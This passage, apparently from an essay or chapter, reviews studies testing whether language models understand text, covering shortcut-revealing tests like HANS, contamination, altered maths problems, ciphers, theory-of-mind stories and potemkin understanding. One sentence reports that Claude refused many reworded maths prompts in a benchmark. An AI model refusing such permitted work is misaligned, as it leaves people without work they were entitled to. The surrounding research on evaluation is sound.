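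Adding misleading sentences to the passages lowered the average F1 score of 16 published systems from 75% to 36%. People's scores also fell, from about 93% to 80%, so the added sentences sometimes misled careful readers too. But the systems lost three times as many points, which suggests that they had mostly been choosing answers from sentences that resembled the question.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019), R. Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen suspected that inference models labeled a hypothesis true whenever the premise contained all its words. In MultiNLI's training set, this rule gave the right answer for 2,158 pairs and the wrong one for only 261. They then built a test called HANS, in which the rule fails half the time. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" contains every word of "The doctor paid the actor", but the second sentence doesn't follow from the first.

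BERT, one of the best models of the time, scored 84% on MultiNLI. On HANS, it was almost always right when the rule gave the correct answer. When the rule gave the wrong answer, BERT was right 4% to 16% of the time, depending on the type of sentence, while guessing would have scored 50%. Adding examples like those in HANS to its training set largely fixed the problem. BERT could evidently learn the difference between active and passive sentences, but its original training had done little to make it use that difference here.

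*Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (2019), by Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao, reports the most complete collapse in performance. They studied a task in which a model reads a reason and a claim and chooses the assumption that connects them. For example, the reason might be that people can choose not to use Google, and the claim that Google is not a harmful monopoly. The model must then choose between the assumption that other search engines do not redirect to Google, which is correct, and the assumption that they all do. BERT's best score was 77%, only three points below the average for people with no training in the task.

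Niven and Kao found that the right assumption contained the word "not" more often than the wrong one did. BERT scored up to 71% when it saw only the two assumptions, without the argument they belonged to. They then added a copy of each problem with the claim reversed. For example, when the claim became that Google is a harmful monopoly, the right assumption became that all other search engines redirect to it. Every word now appeared equally often in right and wrong answers. With this shortcut gone, BERT's best score fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and showed no sign of understanding on this task.

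Later models do better on such tests. RoBERTa, which has BERT's basic design but more training, scored well above chance on HANS. Chenglei Si and colleagues reported in 2022 that GPT-3 scored about 75% on HANS after seeing a few example questions, which was within a few points of its score on ordinary inference questions. Jia and Liang's extra sentences also lowered the scores of later systems less than those of the 2017 ones. Developers of today's leading models rarely report scores on any of these tests, so there is little direct evidence about the newest models. People generally use chatbots without first training them on a benchmark's training set, which reduces the risk of shortcuts because the models have had less opportunity to learn the habits of the benchmark's writers.

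### Direct questions about short texts

Some newer studies ask chatbots a few simple questions many times instead of using large benchmarks. Dentella and colleagues published one in 2024, after critics objected that their earlier tests required models to judge grammar. They wrote 40 short texts using common names and everyday actions. One text reads "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary", and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy. Another reads "Steve hugged Molly and Donna was kissed by Molly", and the question is whether anyone kissed Molly.

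The researchers tested seven models: ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4, Llama 2, Bard, Falcon, Mixtral and Gemini. Each model answered every question three times with no length limit and three times when told to use one word. The researchers also tested 400 people, each on half the questions. The abstract reports 26,680 answers in total, but the numbers in the methods section add up to 25,680.

As a group, the models did no better than chance. ChatGPT-4 was right 83% of the time, Llama 2 and Falcon 66%, and Bard less than half the time. The study's statistical model implies that a typical chatbot was right about 44% of the time when it could write freely and 69% when told to answer in one word. A typical person was right about 95% of the time in both cases.

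The models got some simple questions wrong. In one text, John read to himself, Anthony and Franck, and the question was whether anyone read to Franck. Gemini replied that it was impossible to say, and gave as one reason that it didn't know what John was reading. Dentella and colleagues concluded that the models lacked a real understanding of language.

But the right answer to half of the 40 questions is "no", and in the published examples of these, the text doesn't rule out "yes". The text about Steve and Molly, for instance, doesn't say whether anyone kissed Molly. A reader who assumes that the text mentions everything relevant would answer "no", while a stricter reader would say that the text leaves it open. Such questions therefore test whether a model shares an assumption about conversation as well as whether it can follow who did what to whom.

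A team that included two of the original researchers later repeated the test with newer models and translated the 40 questions into 11 more languages. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees* (Moskvina, Montero and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3, along with 40 native speakers of each language. The table gives the paper's accuracy estimates for five of the 12 languages.

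| Language | People | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95% | 94% | 92% | 91% |
| Italian | 94% | 89% | 91% | 93% |
| English | 94% | 82% | 91% | 75% |
| Greek | 94% | 72% | 66% | 63% |
| Japanese | 98% | 59% | 59% | 51% |

The models matched people in only two of the 36 combinations of model and language, GPT-4o in Spanish and DeepSeek-V3 in Italian. All three models did worse in English than in Spanish, although they were probably trained on far more English text. Moskvina and colleagues suggest that the way models divide text into tokens may suit some languages better than others.

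Dentella and colleagues had treated inconsistent answers as a sign of poor understanding. The newer models were often more consistent than people, Grok-3 in nine languages and DeepSeek-V3 in seven. But in Japanese, one of those seven, DeepSeek-V3 was right only about half the time, so it must have repeated many wrong answers. Consistency alone is therefore poor evidence of understanding.

The models in the follow-up had to answer in one word, and the researchers counted replies such as "unclear" as wrong. Neither study let models reason at length before answering, as newer systems do, and neither included any of the leading models of late 2026. The results show that several widely used chatbots misread sentences that people find easy, but they give little idea of how often current systems would.

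### The cross-language gap

*Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) tested more recent models and varied only the language of the passage. It used 150 articles that the Jehovah's Witnesses had published in English and translated professionally into many other languages. The models read an article in one of 18 languages, but the questions, the reference answers and the models' own answers were always in English, so the test measured how well the models read a language without requiring them to write in it.

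The main score was again F1, which measures the word overlap between the model's answer and the reference answer. On the questions that required inference or interpretation, the models averaged 0.456 when the article was in English. Across 16 other languages, from Icelandic to Fon, which is spoken in Benin, the average was 0.078 (about 17%) lower. The researchers treated Portuguese separately, as an example of a language with plenty of digital text.

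| Model | Loss compared with English |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.062 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.063 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.078 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.084 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.101 |

Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest loss but also the highest score in English, 0.489.

Some of this gap may come from the scoring. If the reference answer is "sold his farm to pay debts" and a model writes "sold his land to settle debts", four of the six words match and the F1 score is 0.67, although the meaning is nearly the same. Another model wrote most of the questions and reference answers from the English articles. A model that reads an article in English can reuse the article's wording, while one that reads it in Nepali has to translate and may choose a different word. This would lower its score even if both models understood the article equally well.

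The results for Portuguese fit this explanation. Models handle Portuguese well, but the loss there was still 0.061, most of the full gap. The other 16 languages had an average extra loss of only 0.016 relative to Portuguese, which may be a better estimate of the difference in comprehension. The extra loss varied widely, though. Models did slightly better in Swahili than in Portuguese, but 0.043 worse in Fon and 0.059 worse in Ayacucho Quechua.

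People also compared pairs of answers without knowing which language each answer was based on. In 62% of the 138 cases where they had a preference, they chose the answer based on the language with more digital text. This is evidence of a real difference in quality, but it doesn't establish how large the difference is.

Da Silva and Eicher also ran a small version of Gururangan's experiment, giving four of the models 36 questions without the articles. The models averaged 0.285. Adding the article in English raised the score by 0.147, so the models could get about two-thirds of their English score without it. Some of that came from general knowledge, and some probably came from common words that would appear in almost any answer. Adding the article in Fon raised the score by only 0.006, which suggests that the models got almost no information from the Fon text.

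### Contamination

A model can also do well because its training data included the test, a problem called contamination. Benchmarks are usually public, and models train on much of the public internet, so this can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Suppose 200 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions have leaked into the training data, and a model gets 95% of those right and 60% of the others. Its overall score is 67%, seven points higher than its score on the questions that didn't leak.

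Levesque and colleagues had feared that the Winograd schemas might leak, and by 2020 OpenAI had found 132 of them in GPT-3's training data, though in a different format from the test. Removing the questions it had flagged lowered GPT-3's score by only 2.6 percentage points, so memorised answers probably explain little of the result. However, such searches look for matching strings of words, so they can miss a question that someone has translated or reworded.

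Outsiders generally can't search a company's training data, but they can compare texts from before and after the date it ends. Da Silva and Eicher did this and found a cross-language gap of 0.076 for older articles and 0.086 for newer ones. The difference is small and uncertain, but it counts against the idea that leaked articles created the gap. Benchmark builders can also keep some questions private or write new ones for each round of testing. Researchers have also tried altering published questions so that a remembered answer is no longer correct.

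### Construct validity and what a high score supports

A benchmark can be free of leaks and still lack construct validity, meaning that it measures the wrong thing. For the 2025 review *Measuring what Matters*, Andrew Bean and colleagues, a team of 29 experts, examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences for this problem. Many were meant to measure something abstract, such as reasoning, but either didn't define it or used a contested definition.

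In their review, Bean and colleagues found that 27% of the benchmarks used questions chosen at least partly for convenience. For example, a mathematics benchmark might reuse an exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners will have picked easy numbers, so a high score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones. Bean and colleagues also warn about unrelated task demands, such as a complicated answer format.

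Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Such checks matter most when a benchmark has few questions. With 273 questions, a score of 90% has a margin of error of about 3.6 percentage points, so the Winograd scores of 90.1% and 88.3% are too close to show that one system was better. Bean and colleagues recommend that builders define what they are measuring, choose questions that represent all of it, check for contamination, analyse models' mistakes, and explain why success on the task is evidence of the ability.

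If a benchmark has no leaked answers and no shortcuts, a high score supports the claim that the model can answer new, similar questions about similar texts in the same format. On an ability-based account, how much understanding this amounts to depends on how much of the subject the questions cover. The Winograd schemas covered a small part of common sense, so even a perfect score would have been a modest achievement on this view. On a model-based account, the score is stronger evidence of understanding if no simpler method could have produced the same answers.

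Researchers can exclude only the shortcuts they have thought of. SNLI appeared in 2015, and researchers had been competing on it for about three years before Gururangan and colleagues published their test that left out the premises. A high score on a benchmark where many people have looked for shortcuts and found none is therefore better evidence of comprehension than the same score on a new benchmark, if the model hasn't seen the questions.

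## Experiments that change the question but not the skill it needs

Researchers found many of the shortcuts in comprehension benchmarks by altering the questions, and the same method works for other skills. If a system has a skill, its score should stay about the same when the questions change in ways irrelevant to that skill, but its answer should change when the facts change.

Suppose Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice as many on Sunday as on Friday. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. The table shows four ways to change the question.

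| Change | Altered question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| New names | Priya picks the same numbers of plums | 190 |
| New numbers | Oliver picks 31 on Friday and 47 on Saturday | 31 + 47 + 62 = 140 |
| Irrelevant clause | Five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average | 190 |
| Relevant clause | Oliver threw away five of Sunday's kiwis | 185 |

A model that has memorised the original answer will fail when the numbers change. A model that subtracts whenever a question singles out some of the fruit will get the last version right but the one about small kiwis wrong, and a model that ignores all such clauses will do the opposite. An experimenter therefore needs both kinds of change to detect both habits.

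Most disputes about these experiments are over whether a change really was irrelevant, or also made the sums harder or the wording ambiguous.

### School arithmetic with new names and numbers

*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) made changes like these to GSM8K, a popular benchmark of school mathematics problems. The team, mostly from Apple, turned 100 problems into templates with slots for names and numbers, and generated 50 versions of each. They tested 25 models on these versions, after showing them eight solved examples. The table gives the percentage of right answers for five models.

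| Model | Original 100 questions | New names and numbers | Two more conditions | An irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 28.3 | 18.6 |

Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names did. Most models did better on the original questions than on the altered ones, which suggested that some originals had leaked into their training data. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from training rather than reasoning. The results from questions with two added conditions are weaker evidence for this, because the extra conditions make the problem harder for anyone.

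The drops in the "new names and numbers" column are small, and critics soon questioned whether they were real. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* used the study by Mirzadeh and colleagues as an example of weak statistics. They had treated each model's score on the 100 original questions as exact, but a score of 85% on 100 questions has a margin of error of about seven points, and Phi-3-mini's score fell by only 4.3 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their method but accept that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions.

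Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the experiment on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows for some problems being harder than others. The change in score was significant for only eight models. They also found that the altered questions tended to contain larger numbers, which they measured by adding up the base-10 logarithms of the numbers in each question. For example, this gives 3.4 for Oliver's 44 and 58 kiwis and would give 5.4 for 440 and 580. Once they allowed for number size, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

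The remaining failures had different causes. For Phi-2, the effect disappeared when the model wrote a short program to do the arithmetic. Phi-2 apparently set up the right calculations but made mistakes in carrying them out. For two other models, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except reliance on patterns learned in training. All 20 models had under 30 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

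### Irrelevant information

The drops in the last column are too large to be due to chance. Adding one irrelevant clause to each question lowered GPT-4o's score by almost 32 points. On the kiwi question, OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190.

A reader might defend that answer because there seems to be no reason to mention the small kiwis unless they didn't count. Other mistakes are harder to defend. One question listed the prices of some school supplies and included the detail that prices were 10% lower last year. The task was to work out how much Liam should pay now, and the right answer is $291. The model o1-preview took 10% off and answered $261.90, which is what he would have paid last year.

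In March 2026, *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* repeated this part of the experiment with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones with distracting clauses. On the full set, scores fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then checked every clause and kept only the 117 questions whose clause was clearly irrelevant, such as one mentioning a discount on orders larger than the order in the question. On these, scores fell by no more than two points, and no fall was distinguishable from zero.

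This is good evidence that ambiguity caused much of the original effect, even for GPT-4o. But the filter may also have removed the hardest questions, because a clause that leads one model to make a mistake is likely to look ambiguous to another. Two models checked the clauses and often disagreed, with one keeping 12% of the questions and the other 36%. Scores hardly fell on either set of questions, which makes the result more convincing.

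Studies of logic puzzles and competition mathematics also find that the strongest models are hard to distract. *QMFOL* (2026) added up to 20 irrelevant rules to logic problems, and GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost less accuracy than most other models. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), most of the open models stayed accurate with 32 irrelevant rules. At least three made no mistakes with 128, but a version of DeepSeek-R1 fell to 65% accuracy with 64. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) altered the text of problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, in 13 ways. Leading models coped well, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. Open models lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

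The kind of distraction matters too. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that reasoning models wrote more and did worse when the added text resembled the question. They seem to have treated this text as useful, much as the systems in Jia and Liang's experiment mistook Jeff Dean for the quarterback.

People's scores also depend on the wording. *Can Language Models Rival Mathematics Students?* (2024) gave reworded mathematics problems, some with irrelevant information, to students with an average age of 16. The students solved 78% of the problems in the usual wording but 63% in one of the altered forms. Five of the problems had at least one form that no student solved. A fall in a model's score is therefore hard to interpret without a human score on the same altered questions.

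### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

A larger change keeps the procedure but alters the rules it works with. Wu, Qiu and colleagues call the resulting problems counterfactual tasks in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). In ordinary arithmetic, 27 + 62 = 89. In base 9, which has no digit 9, the 7 and the 2 make nine, so you write 0 and carry 1. Then 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so the answer is 100. Anyone who understands carrying should be able to do this, but a system that has mostly memorised sums in base 10 will struggle.

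Wu and colleagues designed 11 such tasks. In one, GPT-4 and three other models had to say whether a chess opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped starting places. In another, the models worked with a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. Other tasks used guitars with unusual tunings and maps with the compass directions rearranged.

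A model might fail such a task because it missed the new rule, so Wu and colleagues added an easier question to check for this. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. A model that answers 20 when given 18 has grasped the rule, so if it still gets the additions wrong, the errors have another cause.

The models usually did better than chance under the new rules but consistently worse than under the familiar ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on habits that worked only under the usual rules. This would put the models somewhere between LOOK-UP and EQUATION.

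Most people would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, because they have practised base 10 since childhood, but nobody would conclude that they don't understand addition. With a pencil and enough time, they can usually work through the steps, so the comparison is fairest when the model can write out its working too. Wu and colleagues let the models do this, and GPT-4 still did worse under the new rules. Today's reasoning models have far more training in long written calculations, so these 2023 results are weak evidence of how they would do.

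A dispute about letter puzzles concerned the same issue. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 matched or beat university students on several kinds of analogy. In one kind, the solver sees "a b c d" change to "a b c e" and has to say how "i j k l" should change. The answer is "i j k m", because the last letter moves forward one place in the alphabet.

Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and GPT models similar puzzles with a scrambled alphabet, which they printed above each question. If the scrambled alphabet begins x, l, k, w, b, the same rule changes "x l k w" to "x l k b". People made mistakes too, but scrambling the alphabet affected them much less than it affected the models. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' skill with analogies was less general than people's.

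Webb and his colleagues replied that the new puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar list, which language models were known to do badly. When the researchers let GPT-4 write and run code to find the positions of letters, it solved the scrambled puzzles about as well as people did. This suggests that GPT-4 could find the rule and that counting was the obstacle. Lewis and Mitchell can fairly answer that people needed no such help. Their experiment showed a difference in what people and models could do unaided, but it did not show that the difference was in understanding analogies.

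### Answers that are improbable as text

The next experiments keep the rules fixed and vary only how likely the right answer is as English text. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), by a group led by R. Thomas McCoy, who also built the HANS test, tested models on shift ciphers, among other tasks. The most common shift cipher moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "worm" becomes "jbez" and "warm" becomes "jnez". Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable sentences and only 13% when they were improbable.

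McCoy's group had predicted this from the way models are trained. Suppose a model is decoding the message "He ate the worm bread". The letters it has decoded favour "worm" over "warm" by 5 to 1, but "warm" is 20 times as likely in that sentence. If the model combines the two sources of evidence, "warm" is favoured by 20 to 5, and the model has an 80% chance of writing the wrong word. This would be a sensible way to read smudged handwriting, but it is a poor way to decode a cipher, because the letters determine the answer completely.

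OpenAI's reasoning model o1 still had the problem, but to a lesser degree. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* that o1's accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. The model also tended to write more hidden reasoning when the right answer was improbable.

They also tested whether o1 did better on common tasks, such as sorting words alphabetically, than on rare ones, such as sorting them in reverse. It did about equally well on both kinds of sorting, but its scores were so high that they could have hidden a difference. When every word on the list began with "i", so that o1 had to compare later letters, it did substantially better at alphabetical sorting than at reverse sorting. When it formed acronyms, its accuracy was 100% using first letters and 99.9% using second letters, but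 it used far more tokens with second letters.

These results show that GPT-4 and o1 were not simply carrying out the decoding procedure step by step, since a program that did so would be equally accurate on every message. The models still seem to have had the procedure, because without one they would have decoded hardly any improbable messages. McCoy and colleagues suggest adding components that don't involve judging probability, such as a tool for running Python code. Many current systems have one, and a model that uses it to decode a cipher should no longer be affected by how probable the message is.

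### Stories about false beliefs

Theory of mind is the ability to keep track of what other people believe, want and know. Psychologists often test it in children with stories about false beliefs. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she will believe it contains chocolate. In another, John puts a cat in a basket and goes out, and Mark moves the cat to a box. When John comes back, he will look for the cat in the basket.

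The psychologist Michal Kosinski gave stories of these two kinds to 11 language models. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a research assistant who didn't know the study's purpose wrote 40 new tasks so that the models could not have memorised them. GPT-4 solved 75% of the tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). Kosinski argued that anyone who accepts these tests as evidence about children should either accept that models have theory of mind or reconsider the tests.

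In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) replied to an early version of this work, in which GPT-3.5 had done well. He changed the facts of the stories and measured how GPT-3.5 completed the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of".

| Version of the story | What Sam should believe | Probability of "chocolate" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Chocolate | 99% |
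| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | No reason to believe chocolate | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

GPT-3.5 also gave a 99% probability that Mark, who had moved the cat himself, would think it was still in the basket. It seems to have learned how such stories usually end. Ullman first reported that the model failed on the transparent bag too when the text went on to mention what Sam loves eating. He later found that this failure depended on an accidental double space in his prompt, and that the model correctly favoured popcorn once the extra space was removed.

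Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine answers 100 simple multiplications correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, we suspect that it memorised the easy ones, not that it is 99% of the way to knowing how to multiply. This is a good argument when the new case needs the same skill and little else. The transparent bag meets that condition better than the long multiplication, since a child who can multiply might also get 213 × 261 wrong.

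Kosinski's published study partly answered the objection. Each of the 40 tasks included versions in which the character knows the truth, for example because the container is open, and a model had to get every version right to pass. A model that always predicted a false belief would have scored zero. GPT-4's 75% is therefore much better evidence than the early results for GPT-3.5. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) still want researchers to test for other explanations, such as learned associations, as animal researchers do by building up a case from many different experiments.

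Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, later examined why models fail on the transparent bag. They changed the story in small steps and concluded that models often miss the common-sense fact that someone who looks at a transparent container will recognise what is in it. This would be a gap in the models' knowledge about seeing, not necessarily about beliefs. The gap still matters on an ability-based account, because a person who can't work out what others have seen will often be wrong about what they believe.

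*Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (Strachan et al., 2024) compared GPT and LLaMA2 models with 1,907 people on a wider set of tests. GPT-4 did as well as people or better on false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection, but scored about 60% on recognising a faux pas, against 90% for people. In a typical faux pas story, Sarah spills coffee on her new dress and tells Helen that she was going to wear it to Helen's party, which is meant to be a surprise. The tester asks whether Sarah had remembered that the party was a surprise, and the right answer to questions of this kind is always no.

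LLaMA2 beat people on this test, but Strachan and colleagues found that it tended to answer that characters didn't know things, whether or not the story supported this. GPT-4 scored low, although it often recognised that a remark could offend, because it gave no definite answer about what the speaker knew when the story didn't state it. When the researchers asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know, it usually chose correctly. The scores therefore overstated LLaMA2's ability and understated GPT-4's.

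In *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4 came close to human accuracy on a longer version of the faux pas test. Although they had worded their prompts to discourage vague answers, GPT-4 used words such as "maybe" in up to 42% of its answers across their tests.

In the largest recent replication, *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), Trott, Taylor and colleagues tested 41 open models on 192 short passages in which one character moves another's belongings. The owner watches in half of the passages and is away in the other half. Only 14 of the models reliably changed the probabilities they gave to the old and new locations depending on whether the owner was watching. The best models chose the right location 74.5% of the time, the average model 56.4%, and people 82.7%.

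Larger models did better, but even the largest in the main comparison had only about 32 billion parameters, so the study doesn't test systems like GPT-5. It was mainly meant to find out how much of people's skill a learner could get from language alone. The answer was some but not all of it, since no model's probabilities fully accounted for people's answers. Both people and models were more likely to attribute a false belief when the passage ended with "John thinks the book is in the" than when it ended with John looking for the book, and the models' probabilities did account for this effect in people.

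A model could also pass these tests with a more general skill than reasoning about minds. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, looked inside an open model, Qwen2.5-14B, and found components that respond when a representation no longer matches the world. The same components respond to an out-of-date photograph, which involves nobody's beliefs. The model is therefore doing more than memorising how the stories end. The researchers leave open whether it also has mechanisms specifically for beliefs.

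Another way to avoid the weaknesses of stories is to have the model act on its guesses about someone else. Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, had models and 251 people play repeated games against computer opponents. In one game, an employee decides whether to work or shirk while the employer decides whether to inspect. In the other, a version of rock-paper-scissors, the opponents differed in how far ahead they reasoned. GPT-5 did about as well as people in the first game. In the second, it adapted to each opponent and did better than people.

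Scores in these games can also rise without accurate predictions of the opponent. Older AI models earned more in the employee game when the researchers told them to predict the employer's choice before making their own. Gemini 2.0 Flash improved from 14.2 to 22.4 points, although its predictions were worse than guessing. Something other than correct predictions must have raised its score, perhaps changing its choices more often. Sohail and colleagues therefore fitted models of the players' reasoning to their sequences of choices, in addition to comparing points.

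### Centaur

Centaur is a language model that predicts what people will do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*Centaur*, 2024) made it by further training an existing model, Llama 3.1 70B, on records of experiments written out as text. Each record contains the instructions, what the participant saw and every choice they made. According to *Not Even Wrong* (2025), a critical comment, the records cover over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur predicted choices better than the models psychologists had built for individual tasks.

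Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on altered experiments. In one, they replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and Centaur still predicted people's choices well. They presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition.

In 2025 Wei Liu and Nai Ding of Zhejiang University replaced the instructions of several experiments with an order to choose the letter J every time. A person who read this would press J, so a system that understood it should predict J. Centaur often still predicted the choices that participants had made under the original instructions. It also predicted those choices fairly well when Liu and Ding removed the instructions altogether, and on some tasks it still beat the specialised models.

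Centaur could still predict people's choices without a description of the task because those choices follow patterns. Someone who has just won by pressing J will often press it again, and a model can learn such habits from the record without any information about the game. Centaur predicted best with the original instructions, so it made some use of them. But much of its accuracy remained without any description of the task, so that accuracy was poor evidence that it had understood the task.

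Centaur may have failed because an order to press J every time was unlike anything in its training data, and because the training weakened the original model's ability to follow instructions. The failure still limits what Centaur is good for, since a psychologist who wants to simulate a new experiment needs the predictions to change when the instructions do. *Not Even Wrong* describes Centaur as moving towards a "unified model of behavior sans cognition". *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) similarly questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it.

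### Longer puzzles

Making a puzzle longer without changing its rules should also make no difference to someone who understands it. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. A short procedure solves it for any number of discs, but N discs take at least 2^N − 1 moves. That is 7 moves for three discs, 1,023 for ten and 32,767 for fifteen.

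Apple researchers used this and three other puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) to compare reasoning models with standard versions of the same systems. The standard models did as well or better on easy puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on harder ones. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, both kinds of model failed every time. Many readers took this as proof that the models' reasoning was an illusion.

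*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, argues that some of these failures came from the test. The larger versions of a river-crossing puzzle had no solution, and the models scored zero for not finding one. The Tower of Hanoi required a complete list of moves. At about ten tokens a move, the list for fifteen discs would take about 330,000 tokens, but the models could output only 64,000. When the critics asked for a program that prints the moves instead, the models they tried wrote correct ones.

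The impossible river crossings are a plain error in the experiment. The limit on output explains less of the failure, because the models were already failing at around ten discs, where the full list would take only about 10,000 tokens. But the scoring was strict, since one wrong move made the whole answer count as wrong. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would almost never complete fifteen discs and would complete ten on about 36% of attempts, and a person copying out the thousand moves for ten discs by hand might do no better.

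Apple's team also put the procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to follow it. The models still failed at about the same number of discs. They could not reliably carry out the procedure over hundreds of steps, so finding it was not the main obstacle.

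## Whether models can use the concepts they can explain

GPT-4o can correctly explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. But when a user asked it to complete a verse in that scheme, it supplied words that didn't rhyme, and when asked whether they rhymed, it answered that they didn't. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that no person would give this combination of answers. They call such failures potemkins, after the fake villages said to have looked real from the front.

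### Keystone questions

An exam covers only a few of the questions one could ask about a subject. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that exams still work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one well-chosen question can expose the mistake.

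To make this precise, let X be all the strings relevant to a concept, such as every poem that might be a haiku. An interpretation is a function f that gives each string a 1 if it is a valid use of the concept and a 0 if it is not. The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people can hold. A keystone set S is a minimal set of strings for which

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

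A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation agrees with f* on all of S but differs from it elsewhere. Each string the model gets wrong is a potemkin.

Suppose people misunderstand haikus in only two ways, and a model has a third misunderstanding:

| Interpretation of "haiku" | 5-7-5 poem | 5-8-5 poem | 7-5-5 poem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Person who expects 5-8-5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
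| Person who accepts any three lines | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Model that accepts any three lines with 17 syllables in total | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The 5-8-5 poem is a keystone set on its own, because only a person with the correct interpretation rejects it. The model also rejects it, because it has 18 syllables. But the model wrongly accepts the 7-5-5 poem, so that poem is a potemkin. An exam designed for people is a valid test of models if models misunderstand only in the ways that people do.

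The logic is sound, but nobody has a complete list of human misunderstandings. If even one person believes that any three lines with 17 syllables make a haiku, the 5-8-5 poem is not a keystone for people either. *Concept Representations in Vector Space* (2026) cites studies in which people differed widely over what defines a concept and what falls under it. A critical blog post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, adds that students often pass exams by memorising definitions and standard problems. Since exams are imperfect tests of people too, the practical question is how much less they show about models.

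### From definitions to uses

Mancoridis and colleagues treated a correct definition as the keystone and tested whether seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, could use the concepts they had defined. The concepts were 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined them correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they failed to use a concept after defining it correctly.

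| Task | Example | Potemkin rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | Say whether two words form a slant rhyme | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship, using dialogue and the word "gravity" | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | Fill a gap in a poem to make it a haiku | 0.40 | 40% |

Guessing would get half of the classification questions right, so the researchers doubled the share of wrong answers on that task, making a rate of 1 equivalent to chance. They didn't double the rates for generation and editing, so the models failed 40% of those tasks. The blog post objects that doubling makes the numbers look worse and halves all three rates to undo it, which understates the failures in generation and editing.

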